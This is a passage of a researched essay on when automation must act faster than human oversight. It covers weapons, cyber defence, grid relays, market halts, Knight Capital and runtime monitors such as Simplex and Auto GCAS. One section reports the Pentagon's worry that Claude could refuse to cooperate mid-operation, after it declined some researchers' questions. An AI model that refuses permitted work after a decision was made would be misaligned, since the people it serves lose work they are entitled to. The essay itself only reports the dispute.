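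Delay can also reveal a mistake. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Petrov had minutes to decide because the supposed missiles had so far to travel. In the Tornado case, too, the Patriot crew would probably have corrected the classification if they had waited. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The value of a delay therefore depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and how much new information will arrive before the last moment to fire.

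A side that responds faster also makes mistakes faster, and some of those mistakes hit its own forces. The day after the Tornado's crew died, a US F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery.

Having time to review a target helps only if the reviewer uses it to check. The Cipher Brief's essay asks what a human reviewer of AI-generated targets actually does. Repeating the AI's work would lose most of its speed, but a reviewer can sometimes add a useful check without doing so, because checking a target can be much quicker than finding one. Someone who knows the area, for example, may see at once that a listed building is a school. But The Straits Times notes that AI can vastly increase the number of potential targets even where people make the final decision. A reviewer who receives 100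 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, and automation bias makes it tempting to approve them.

### Cyber attacks

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to cyber capabilities. According to The Cipher Brief's essay, removing people is easier to justify in cyber operations because a mistake usually harms a network rather than a person. The essay relies on the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a coalition of cybersecurity researchers. It measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one hour by the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028.

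The projections extend a short and very steep trend, so they could easily be wrong. The clock also measures the time to the first attack anywhere, so most organisations have longer than it suggests. But the essay's practical point holds even if the first attack takes a day to come. AI tools can now write a repair for a flaw they find, but if the repair then waits two days for a reviewer, attackers may exploit the flaw first.

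The times are shorter once an intruder is inside a network. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a CrowdStrike report of attackers using AI to move from one computer to another in 27 seconds, and a Mandiant report of one group of attackers handing its access to another in 22 seconds. Both figures come from companies that sell defences against such attacks, and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi don't say how typical the cases are. If an analyst takes five minutes to read and act on an alert, an intruder who moves every 27 seconds could reach 11 more computers.

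Defensive software can respond within seconds by disconnecting a computer or locking an account. If it is wrong, an employee loses an hour's work and a technician reverses the action. This makes cyber defence a better candidate for automation than a missile battery, as long as the response stays small. But attackers often work through hijacked computers, so an automatic counterattack could disable a hospital's machines instead of the attackers' own.

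Automatic repairs can also do more damage than an attack. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected machines couldn't restart properly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company has since promised to release such updates in stages. Trying a repair on one computer in a hundred and watching for a few minutes takes far less time than a two-day review, and it would have limited the damage to a small fraction of those machines.

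### Autonomous drones and the UN talks in late 2026

Jamming has led to more autonomous drones in Ukraine. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, Kateryna Bondar describes drones that lock on to a target and fly the last stretch alone. She reports that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The operator still chooses the target, so these drones follow the compromise rule for a lost link.

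Drones that choose their own targets are harder to document, because the wreckage may not show whether a person or the software chose the target. Activists say that armed forces have already used these drones in some conflicts, but not widely (Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The US military is preparing for more of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

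Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Before the review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for these weapons. About 100 countries supported the proposal, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

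After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the members agreed on a weaker measure. A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

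The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restricts the others. Such a treaty would probably still allow Phalanx, since it defends a ship against missiles and its crew can switch it off. It would be less likely to allow the drones in the valley. Countries that resist a treaty therefore have to argue that they need autonomy for attack as well as for missile defense.

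If the competitive argument is right, countries at war will refuse limits on autonomous weapons. Russia did obstruct UN talks on such limits, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine may expect any treaty to bind Russia too, or to allow the drones Ukraine already uses.

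### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, a company's contract terms became another possible limit. In February 2026 Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account based on Al Jazeera and Reuters. In March the Pentagon used two laws to declare the company a supply chain risk, which allowed it to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

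Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found that the government had made that designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

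The appeals court's reasoning is directly relevant to who may stop a machine. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It pointed out that Claude had declined some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court considered this fear reasonable and didn't require hostile intent by Anthropic. The dissenting judge thought the law required it.

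A refusal in the middle of an operation could be dangerous because there may be no time to deal with it, just as a crew using Phalanx has no time to deliberate. But a military knows a contract's restrictions beforehand, so it can plan around them or buy another product. The Pentagon's stronger argument is that nobody can specify in advance everything a model will refuse. However, if the government alone sets the limits, the public has to rely on doctrine that the Pentagon doesn't publish and on policies such as Directive 3000.09, whose central phrase is deliberately flexible.

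Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

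## Power grids and financial markets, where protection is already automatic

Governments still argue about how much a weapon may do without human approval, but power engineers automated protection against short circuits about a century ago, because a short circuit can wreck equipment before anyone in a control room reaches a switch. Stock exchanges adopted automatic protection more recently. In both fields, people choose the settings beforehand, simple devices act first, and people then deal with the results.

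### How a relay disconnects a line

A protective relay measures the electricity flowing through a piece of equipment and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings cross a set limit. On long transmission lines, engineers often use a distance relay, which divides voltage by current to get the impedance. A short circuit draws a large current and pulls the voltage down, so the measured impedance drops, and it drops further when the fault is closer to the relay.

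Suppose a line has an impedance of 20 ohms from end to end. It normally carries 1,000 amps at 200,000 volts, so the relay measures 200 ohms. If a tree touches the line halfway along, the reading falls to about 10 ohms. Engineers set the relay to trip immediately if the reading falls below 16 ohms, which covers 80 per cent of the line and leaves a margin for measurement error.

1. The relay detects the fault within one or two cycles of the alternating current, or 17 to 33 milliseconds at 60 cycles per second.
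2. The breaker pulls its contacts apart. An arc forms between them and goes out when the current next passes through zero, two or three cycles later.
3. A relay at the other end of the line does the same, and the line is dead in about a tenth of a second.

Many relays also provide backup for the next line, in case that line's breaker sticks. The relay in the example might trip if it measures less than 60 ohms for a full second. The delay gives the nearer relay time to act first.

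### Cutting off customers as frequency falls

Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. If a power station fails, the others must deliver more energy than their turbines supply. The extra energy comes from their rotation, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls:

fall in hertz per second = shortfall × normal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia)

When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls at a rate that depends on the size of the loss and on the grid's inertia, which is the number of seconds for which the running generators' stored rotational energy could supply their full capacity. On a 50-hertz grid with 4 seconds of inertia, losing 10 per cent of that capacity makes the frequency fall by 0.1 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.625 hertz per second. Without any response, the frequency reaches about 47.5 hertz in 4 seconds. Below that level, other power stations start to disconnect to protect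 themselves, which makes the shortfall worse.

Relays at substations prevent this by disconnecting customers in stages. Britain's Grid Code sets these thresholds for England and Wales:

| Frequency | Demand disconnected | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 48.8 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 48.75 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 48.7 Hz | 10% | 20% |
| 48.6 Hz | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 48.5 Hz | 7.5% | 35% |
| 48.4 Hz | 7.5% | 42.5% |
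| 48.2 Hz | 7.5% | 50% |
| 48.0 Hz | 5% | 55% |
| 47.8 Hz | 5% | 60% |

In the example, the first two stages remove enough demand to match the lost supply. But the frequency could fall below 48.7 hertz before the first breakers open, so the third stage might operate too and cut off more people than necessary.

Engineers decided years in advance which frequencies would trigger each stage of disconnection, how large each stage would be and which districts would lose power in it. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, a wind farm and a gas plant lost output at almost the same time, and the first stage disconnected about 1.1 million customers. This gave operators time to bring up reserves, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes. But dozens of commuter trains had shut down when the frequency fell, and some could not restart until a technician reached them.

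### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to the Cleveland-Akron area, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

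Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled, and nothing alerted the operators. A backup computer took over the program and failed for the same reason. Between 3:05 and 3:41 three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Relays correctly disconnected each line, but no alarm sounded. Neighbouring utilities phoned about problems, but the operators, whose screens looked normal, did not understand what the calls meant.

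The operators had an hour to act between the loss of the first line and the start of the wider collapse. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron during that hour, about 2 per cent of what the blackout eventually disconnected, could have prevented the collapse. But operators who think the grid is healthy have no reason to black out part of a city, and the area had no scheme to cut demand automatically when voltage fell.

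At 4:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, although the line had no short circuit. The line was carrying extra power from the lines already lost, and its voltage was low. In the earlier example, 3,200 amps at 180,000 volts gives 56 ohms, which is below the backup setting of 60, so after one second the relay disconnects the overloaded line as it would for a distant fault. The Sammis–Star relay worked as its engineers had set it to. The line's power moved to other lines, where more relays tripped for similar reasons, and by 4:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down.

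The relays saved most of the equipment, so operators could restore supply within days instead of waiting months for new transformers. They failed to protect the grid because each measured conditions only at its own end of one line. A later North American standard, PRC-023, requires engineers to set such relays so that they don't trip at 150 per cent of a line's highest emergency rating, even with the voltage down to 85 per cent. If their alarms work, operators then have time to relieve an overload.

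### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout happened much faster. The timeline below, up to 12:33:21, comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings of a panel convened by Europe's association of grid operators. The last entry comes from T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
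| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The direct-current links to France trip, and the system collapses |

High voltage started the cascade. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which shuttles between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it and lower the voltage. Each Spanish generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators.

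The panel found no single root cause. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* explains that Spain let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440, which left almost no margin. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not respond to voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required, at no financial cost. Measures that operators had taken to calm oscillations also raised the voltage, though at first it stayed within limits.

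Automatic load shedding operated, but it responds to falling frequency and could not correct excess voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Spain's shunt reactors would have helped, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage down, and Power Magazine reports that they had no time to make the decisions needed to reconnect them. The second loss of generation came 19 seconds after the first.

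The operators in Ohio had an hour to act but didn't know it, so working alarms might have been enough. In Spain, better alarms would have helped little in those last 26 seconds. Many generators there also had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs, whereas the Ohio relays followed their settings, which were themselves the problem. The panel recommends updating automatic defence plans to deal with rapid voltage changes, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says its proposed solutions can be deployed with existing technology. Protective devices did stop the collapse from spreading deeper into Europe. Power returned throughout Portugal after about 12 hours and throughout Spain after almost 16.

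### The flash crash and a pause of five seconds

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American markets, published the official account that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of trading records.

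At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its software a sales target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the target for the next would be 1,800. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600, even though there were no new buyers.

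The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

Stop Logic looks for a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. During the pause nobody can trade, but buyers can submit orders for the exchange to match against the waiting sales. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let in the buyers who turned the market around. The timing supports this explanation, but one recovery can't show what prices would have done without the pause. The market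 also remained fragile. FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon became small again, but with far fewer orders at those prices than before.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders ahead of slower traders. They recommend adding short automatic pauses, each followed by an auction to restart trading.

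The five-second pause was about twice the average time a driver needs to take over a car, but far too short for most people to find out why a market has fallen. It probably helped mainly by giving other firms' software time to submit orders. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

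### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

While Stop Logic protected a market from many traders at once, Knight Capital needed protection from one of its own programs. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at the broker, which handled about a tenth of US share trading.

In July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

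When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received real orders carrying the signal. Power Peg began buying and selling shares, and without its counter it had nothing to make it stop. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of other shares. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

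People had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read such messages. After the opening, senior staff noticed a huge position building in one account. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair this one while it was trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

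The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at the limit would have triggered in roughly one second. It would also have stopped some legitimate trading, but at a tiny fraction of what the unwanted positions cost. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

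The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 requiring brokers to block orders that exceed set financial limits, have implausible prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and judged them sufficient, without considering what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

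### Halts that give time and halts that take it away

A pre-trade check inspects each order before it reaches the market. Price limits and halts apply to a single share or the whole market, and longer halts give people time to think.

| US safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | An order breaks the broker's limits | The broker's system rejects the order |
| Stop Logic | Stop-loss orders threaten to set off a price cascade | Futures trading pauses, for five seconds in 2010 |
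| Price band for a large company's share | A price more than 5% from its recent average | Nobody can trade outside the band, and a five-minute pause follows if the price stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day | Trading normally stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Trading stops until the next day |

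The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. Its members had an interest in that conclusion, but each halt gave investors 15 minutes to read the news, find cash and decide what to do.

The prospect of a halt can also speed up selling, because people who expect the market to close may sell early to avoid being trapped. Their sales bring the closure nearer, which economists call the magnet effect. China seems to have experienced it in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the market fell to the 7 per cent limit within about two minutes of reopening from the first halt. Regulators suspended the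 rule that evening, after four trading days.

Investors were already frightened that week, so prices might have kept falling anyway. The design made matters worse by leaving only two percentage points between the limit that triggered a short pause and the one that stopped trading until the next day, whereas the American limits are six or seven points apart. More systematic evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that in Taiwan, where share prices could move by at most 7 per cent a day, prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but it found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. People may rush to buy before a limit more than they rush to sell.

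### What a driving system lacks

A distance relay needs two measurements, load shedding needs one, and the block that would have saved Knight needed only the size of the firm's positions. Because these systems use so few inputs, engineers can test them across their whole range and know exactly when they will act. Engineers can still choose the wrong measurement, as happened in Spain, where load shedding measured frequency during a voltage crisis.

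A learned driving system has no equivalent number to monitor. It has to work out from millions of camera and other sensor values whether a child at the kerb is waiting or about to run. Uber's software in Tempe kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, and a fixed limit on a single reading would not have determined what she was or where she was going.

These safeguards also have a fallback that people have judged acceptable beforehand, such as disconnecting a line or rejecting an order. The fallback can still cause harm. Disconnecting a line can make that line safe but put the rest of the grid in more danger, and halting a market prevents people who need to sell from doing so. But stopping a vehicle can create physical hazards that a 15-minute market halt does not. A car at motorway speed needs a clear stretch of road to stop, and the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco's intersections obstructed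 other traffic.

The third advantage is long experience, which driving companies also have to some extent. Engineers have used relays against real short circuits for a century and have changed the settings after failures such as Ohio's. Robotaxis have driven many millions of miles, but retraining a driving model can alter its behaviour in situations where nobody intended a change, whereas moving a relay's threshold from 60 ohms to 50 changes only what happens between those values. Knight's forgotten function shows that ordinary software can also fail after an update, so a long record is evidence only about the version that was running at the time.

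Parts of driving are similar to a relay's job. A car can measure its distance from the lorry ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and a simple automatic brake can act on those two numbers. The same brake would not respond to a school bus with its stop arms out on the other side of the road.

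## How an automatic supervisor works, and the case for using one

An automatic supervisor is a component that checks another system's actions while that system runs and can block or replace them without a person. One example is an automatic brake that monitors the gap to the lorry ahead. The usual argument for such devices is that some harms must be prevented within seconds, people can't act that fast, and a machine can. The argument needs two more premises, which its advocates often leave out.

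| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some harms leave a very short time budget | Measurements of the hazard, such as closing speeds and stopping distances |
| People can't intervene within that budget | Takeover times, including the slowest |
| An automatic check can | How often it detects the hazard and acts in time, in the conditions it will meet |
| Its interventions prevent more harm than they cause | Counts of needless or badly timed interventions and their results |
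| A supervised fast system is better than a slower, more restricted one, or none | A comparison with those options |

The evidence for the first two premises is strong in cases like a child running into the road or a supersonic missile, but weaker for much of the software that advocates write about. Kazim's article for SiliconANGLE mentions market crashes, runaway advertising spending and mass account lockouts that spread before anyone noticed. These examples support the claim that people can be too slow, but they don't show how often an AI monitor would have caught the problem.

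In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel complains that his team's platform sent two million messages a second while legal reviews of each new algorithm took weeks. But a review before release has no time budget in the sense used here, because waiting costs the company money and endangers nobody. Chandel also says that automated compliance has proved more reliable than manual review, but gives no figures. When a reader objected to a system governing itself, he answered much as Kazim did, that people would write the rules and handle high-stakes cases. Passing a case to a person works for a payment, which can wait, but not for an aircraft in a dive, which can't be paused while a person decides.

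### The Simplex design

Engineers have worked on the third premise for decades. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets a machine use control software that nobody has proved safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as one of a family of methods that check a controller while it runs. Simplex has three main parts: a capable but unproven primary controller, a simple backup that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Many times a second, they do the following:

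1. The primary controller proposes an action, such as holding the car's speed.
2. The monitor predicts the machine's state one step later if it takes that action.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor lets the action through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over, for instance by braking.
5. The monitor returns control to the primary controller when it is safe to do so.

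The monitor has to act before something goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent a crash. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) call a state "admissible" if it breaks no safety limits and "recoverable" if the backup can also keep the system within those limits from then on. The car's state is admissible but not recoverable.

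In words, the switching rule is to allow an action only if the machine will still be recoverable afterwards. In symbols:

u = p if F(x, p) is in R; otherwise u = b

Here x is the machine's current state, p is the action the primary controller proposes, and b is the backup's action. F(x, p) is the predicted state one step after taking action p, R is the set of recoverable states, and u is the action the machine actually takes.

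The car in the earlier example is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped lorry. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 64.3 metres to stop, so at this speed it is recoverable if the lorry is at least that far away. Its monitor checks ten times a second. At 68 metres, the driving software proposes to hold its speed. By the next check the car would be 65 metres away and could still stop, so the monitor allows it. If the software had proposed to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car would have been just under 65 metres away by the next check and would have needed just over 65 to stop. The monitor would have braked instead, and the car would have stopped almost 4 metres short of the lorry.

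### Firing late and firing too often

If the brake fires half a second late in this example, the car starts braking at 53 metres and hits the lorry at 45 km/h. A wrong assumption about the machine can also cause a collision. If the monitor is set for a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but the wet road allows only 4, the brake fires at 68 metres as designed and the car hits the lorry at 68 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it.

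Engineers can add a safety margin, but if the margin is too large, the monitor keeps interrupting the primary controller when it is doing nothing dangerous. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the success of Simplex depends on a switching rule that is safe without giving up too much performance.

A monitor can also switch back and forth. If it returns control as soon as the car is recoverable, the driving software may repeat the proposal that caused the problem, and the brakes come on again. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter" and note that it can wear out equipment and make for an unpleasant ride. Mehmood and colleagues prevent it with a stricter test for handing control back:

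switch to the backup if h < λ; switch back if h > mλ

The backup takes over when the safety margin h falls below λ, the most it could shrink in one step, and keeps control until h exceeds m times λ, where m is greater than 1. If λ is 3 metres and m is 10, these thresholds are 3 and 30 metres. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead makes the backup keep control for a minimum time, so that the machine has settled before the switch. Another method adjusts the proposed action only as much as safety requires, for example by easing off the accelerator. This gives a smoother ride but takes more computation.

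### What the design guarantees

Simplex's main attraction is that engineers need to prove only the simple parts safe. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the primary controller proposes, so engineers can retrain a learned driving model without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still think some confidence in the primary controller is necessary, even with a monitor.

The guarantee also depends on the monitor and backup running in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the primary controller. If an operating system crash stops the monitor or the backup, the machine has no protection.

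The hardest part is usually working out which states are recoverable. For a car approaching a wall, one formula is enough. For an aircraft among mountains, the monitor can simulate the escape manoeuvre repeatedly during flight and act when the simulated path gets too close to the ground. Small measurement errors matter more the further ahead it simulates.

Mehmood and colleagues extend Simplex to groups with no central controller. Each robot has its own monitor and backup, and each takes half the responsibility for staying clear of any neighbour. They prove that if every robot follows the scheme and starts from a recoverable state, none will collide. A person couldn't supervise a swarm this way. However, the proof covers only limits that apply to one robot or a pair of neighbours, and three robotaxis waiting for one another at a junction can block the road without breaking any such limit.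 In the flocking example, the proof also assumes that robots sense their neighbours accurately.

### How far behind should a car stay?

A driving supervisor needs a definition of danger that it can calculate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work for Mobileye, which sells driving systems. RSS has five rules, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind", for which they give this minimum gap:

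d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

- d is the minimum safe gap between the two cars, or zero if the result is negative.
- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
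- b_max is the hardest the front car will brake.

The formula describes a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as b_max allows. The rear car speeds up until its response time ends, then brakes only as hard as b_min requires. The gap must be large enough for both to stop without touching.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with an acceleration of 2, minimum braking of 4 and maximum braking of 8, all in metres per second squared.

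| | Response time 0.2 s | Response time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the rear car covers before braking | 6.04 m | 47.25 m |
| Plus its braking distance | 115.52 m | 136.13 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Minimum gap | 65.31 m | 127.13 m |

A machine that responds in 0.2 seconds can therefore follow at about half the distance needed by a person who takes 1.5 seconds. But most of the machine's 65-metre gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap falls to 7.6 metres. The assumed braking rates matter as much as the machine's response time, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

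They acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, for example by crashing into a stationary lorry and stopping almost at once. Assuming that every car ahead could do this would be safer, but it would require a gap of about 122 metres even with the faster response, and other drivers on a busy motorway would keep moving into it. The formula also assumes that the front car isn't rolling backwards, so they give a different one for cars moving towards each other.

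*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs that cars which follow the RSS distance rules in its model don't collide. Such proofs assume that the measurements are correct. If sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 10 per cent, the calculated safe gap shrinks by almost 12 metres. If they miss the car, the software cannot calculate a gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object.

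### Pulling up an F-16

The US Air Force has used a supervisor of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system starts this manoeuvre when waiting any longer would bring the aircraft too close to the ground during the recovery.

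In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times in about four seconds, as the jet fell through 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Around the time of the third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the danger and responded, but he could only radio the pilot, who was unconscious.

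Crashes of this type cause 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the US Air Force article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft across more than 600 equipped jets. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the same totals as minimums. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths. Lockheed and the laboratory developed the system with NASA, so all of these figures come from organisations with an interest in its success.

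Crediting the system with a save also means judging what would have happened without it. Popular Science describes two blackouts in Nevada in which the pilots woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to finish it. Pilots sometimes wake without help from a machine. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot blacked out in an F-16 that did not have Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). But one of the Nevada jets was only 2,600 feet above the ground when the system acted, less than three seconds from impact at the rate the Arizona jet fell, so the system probably saved at least some of these pilots.

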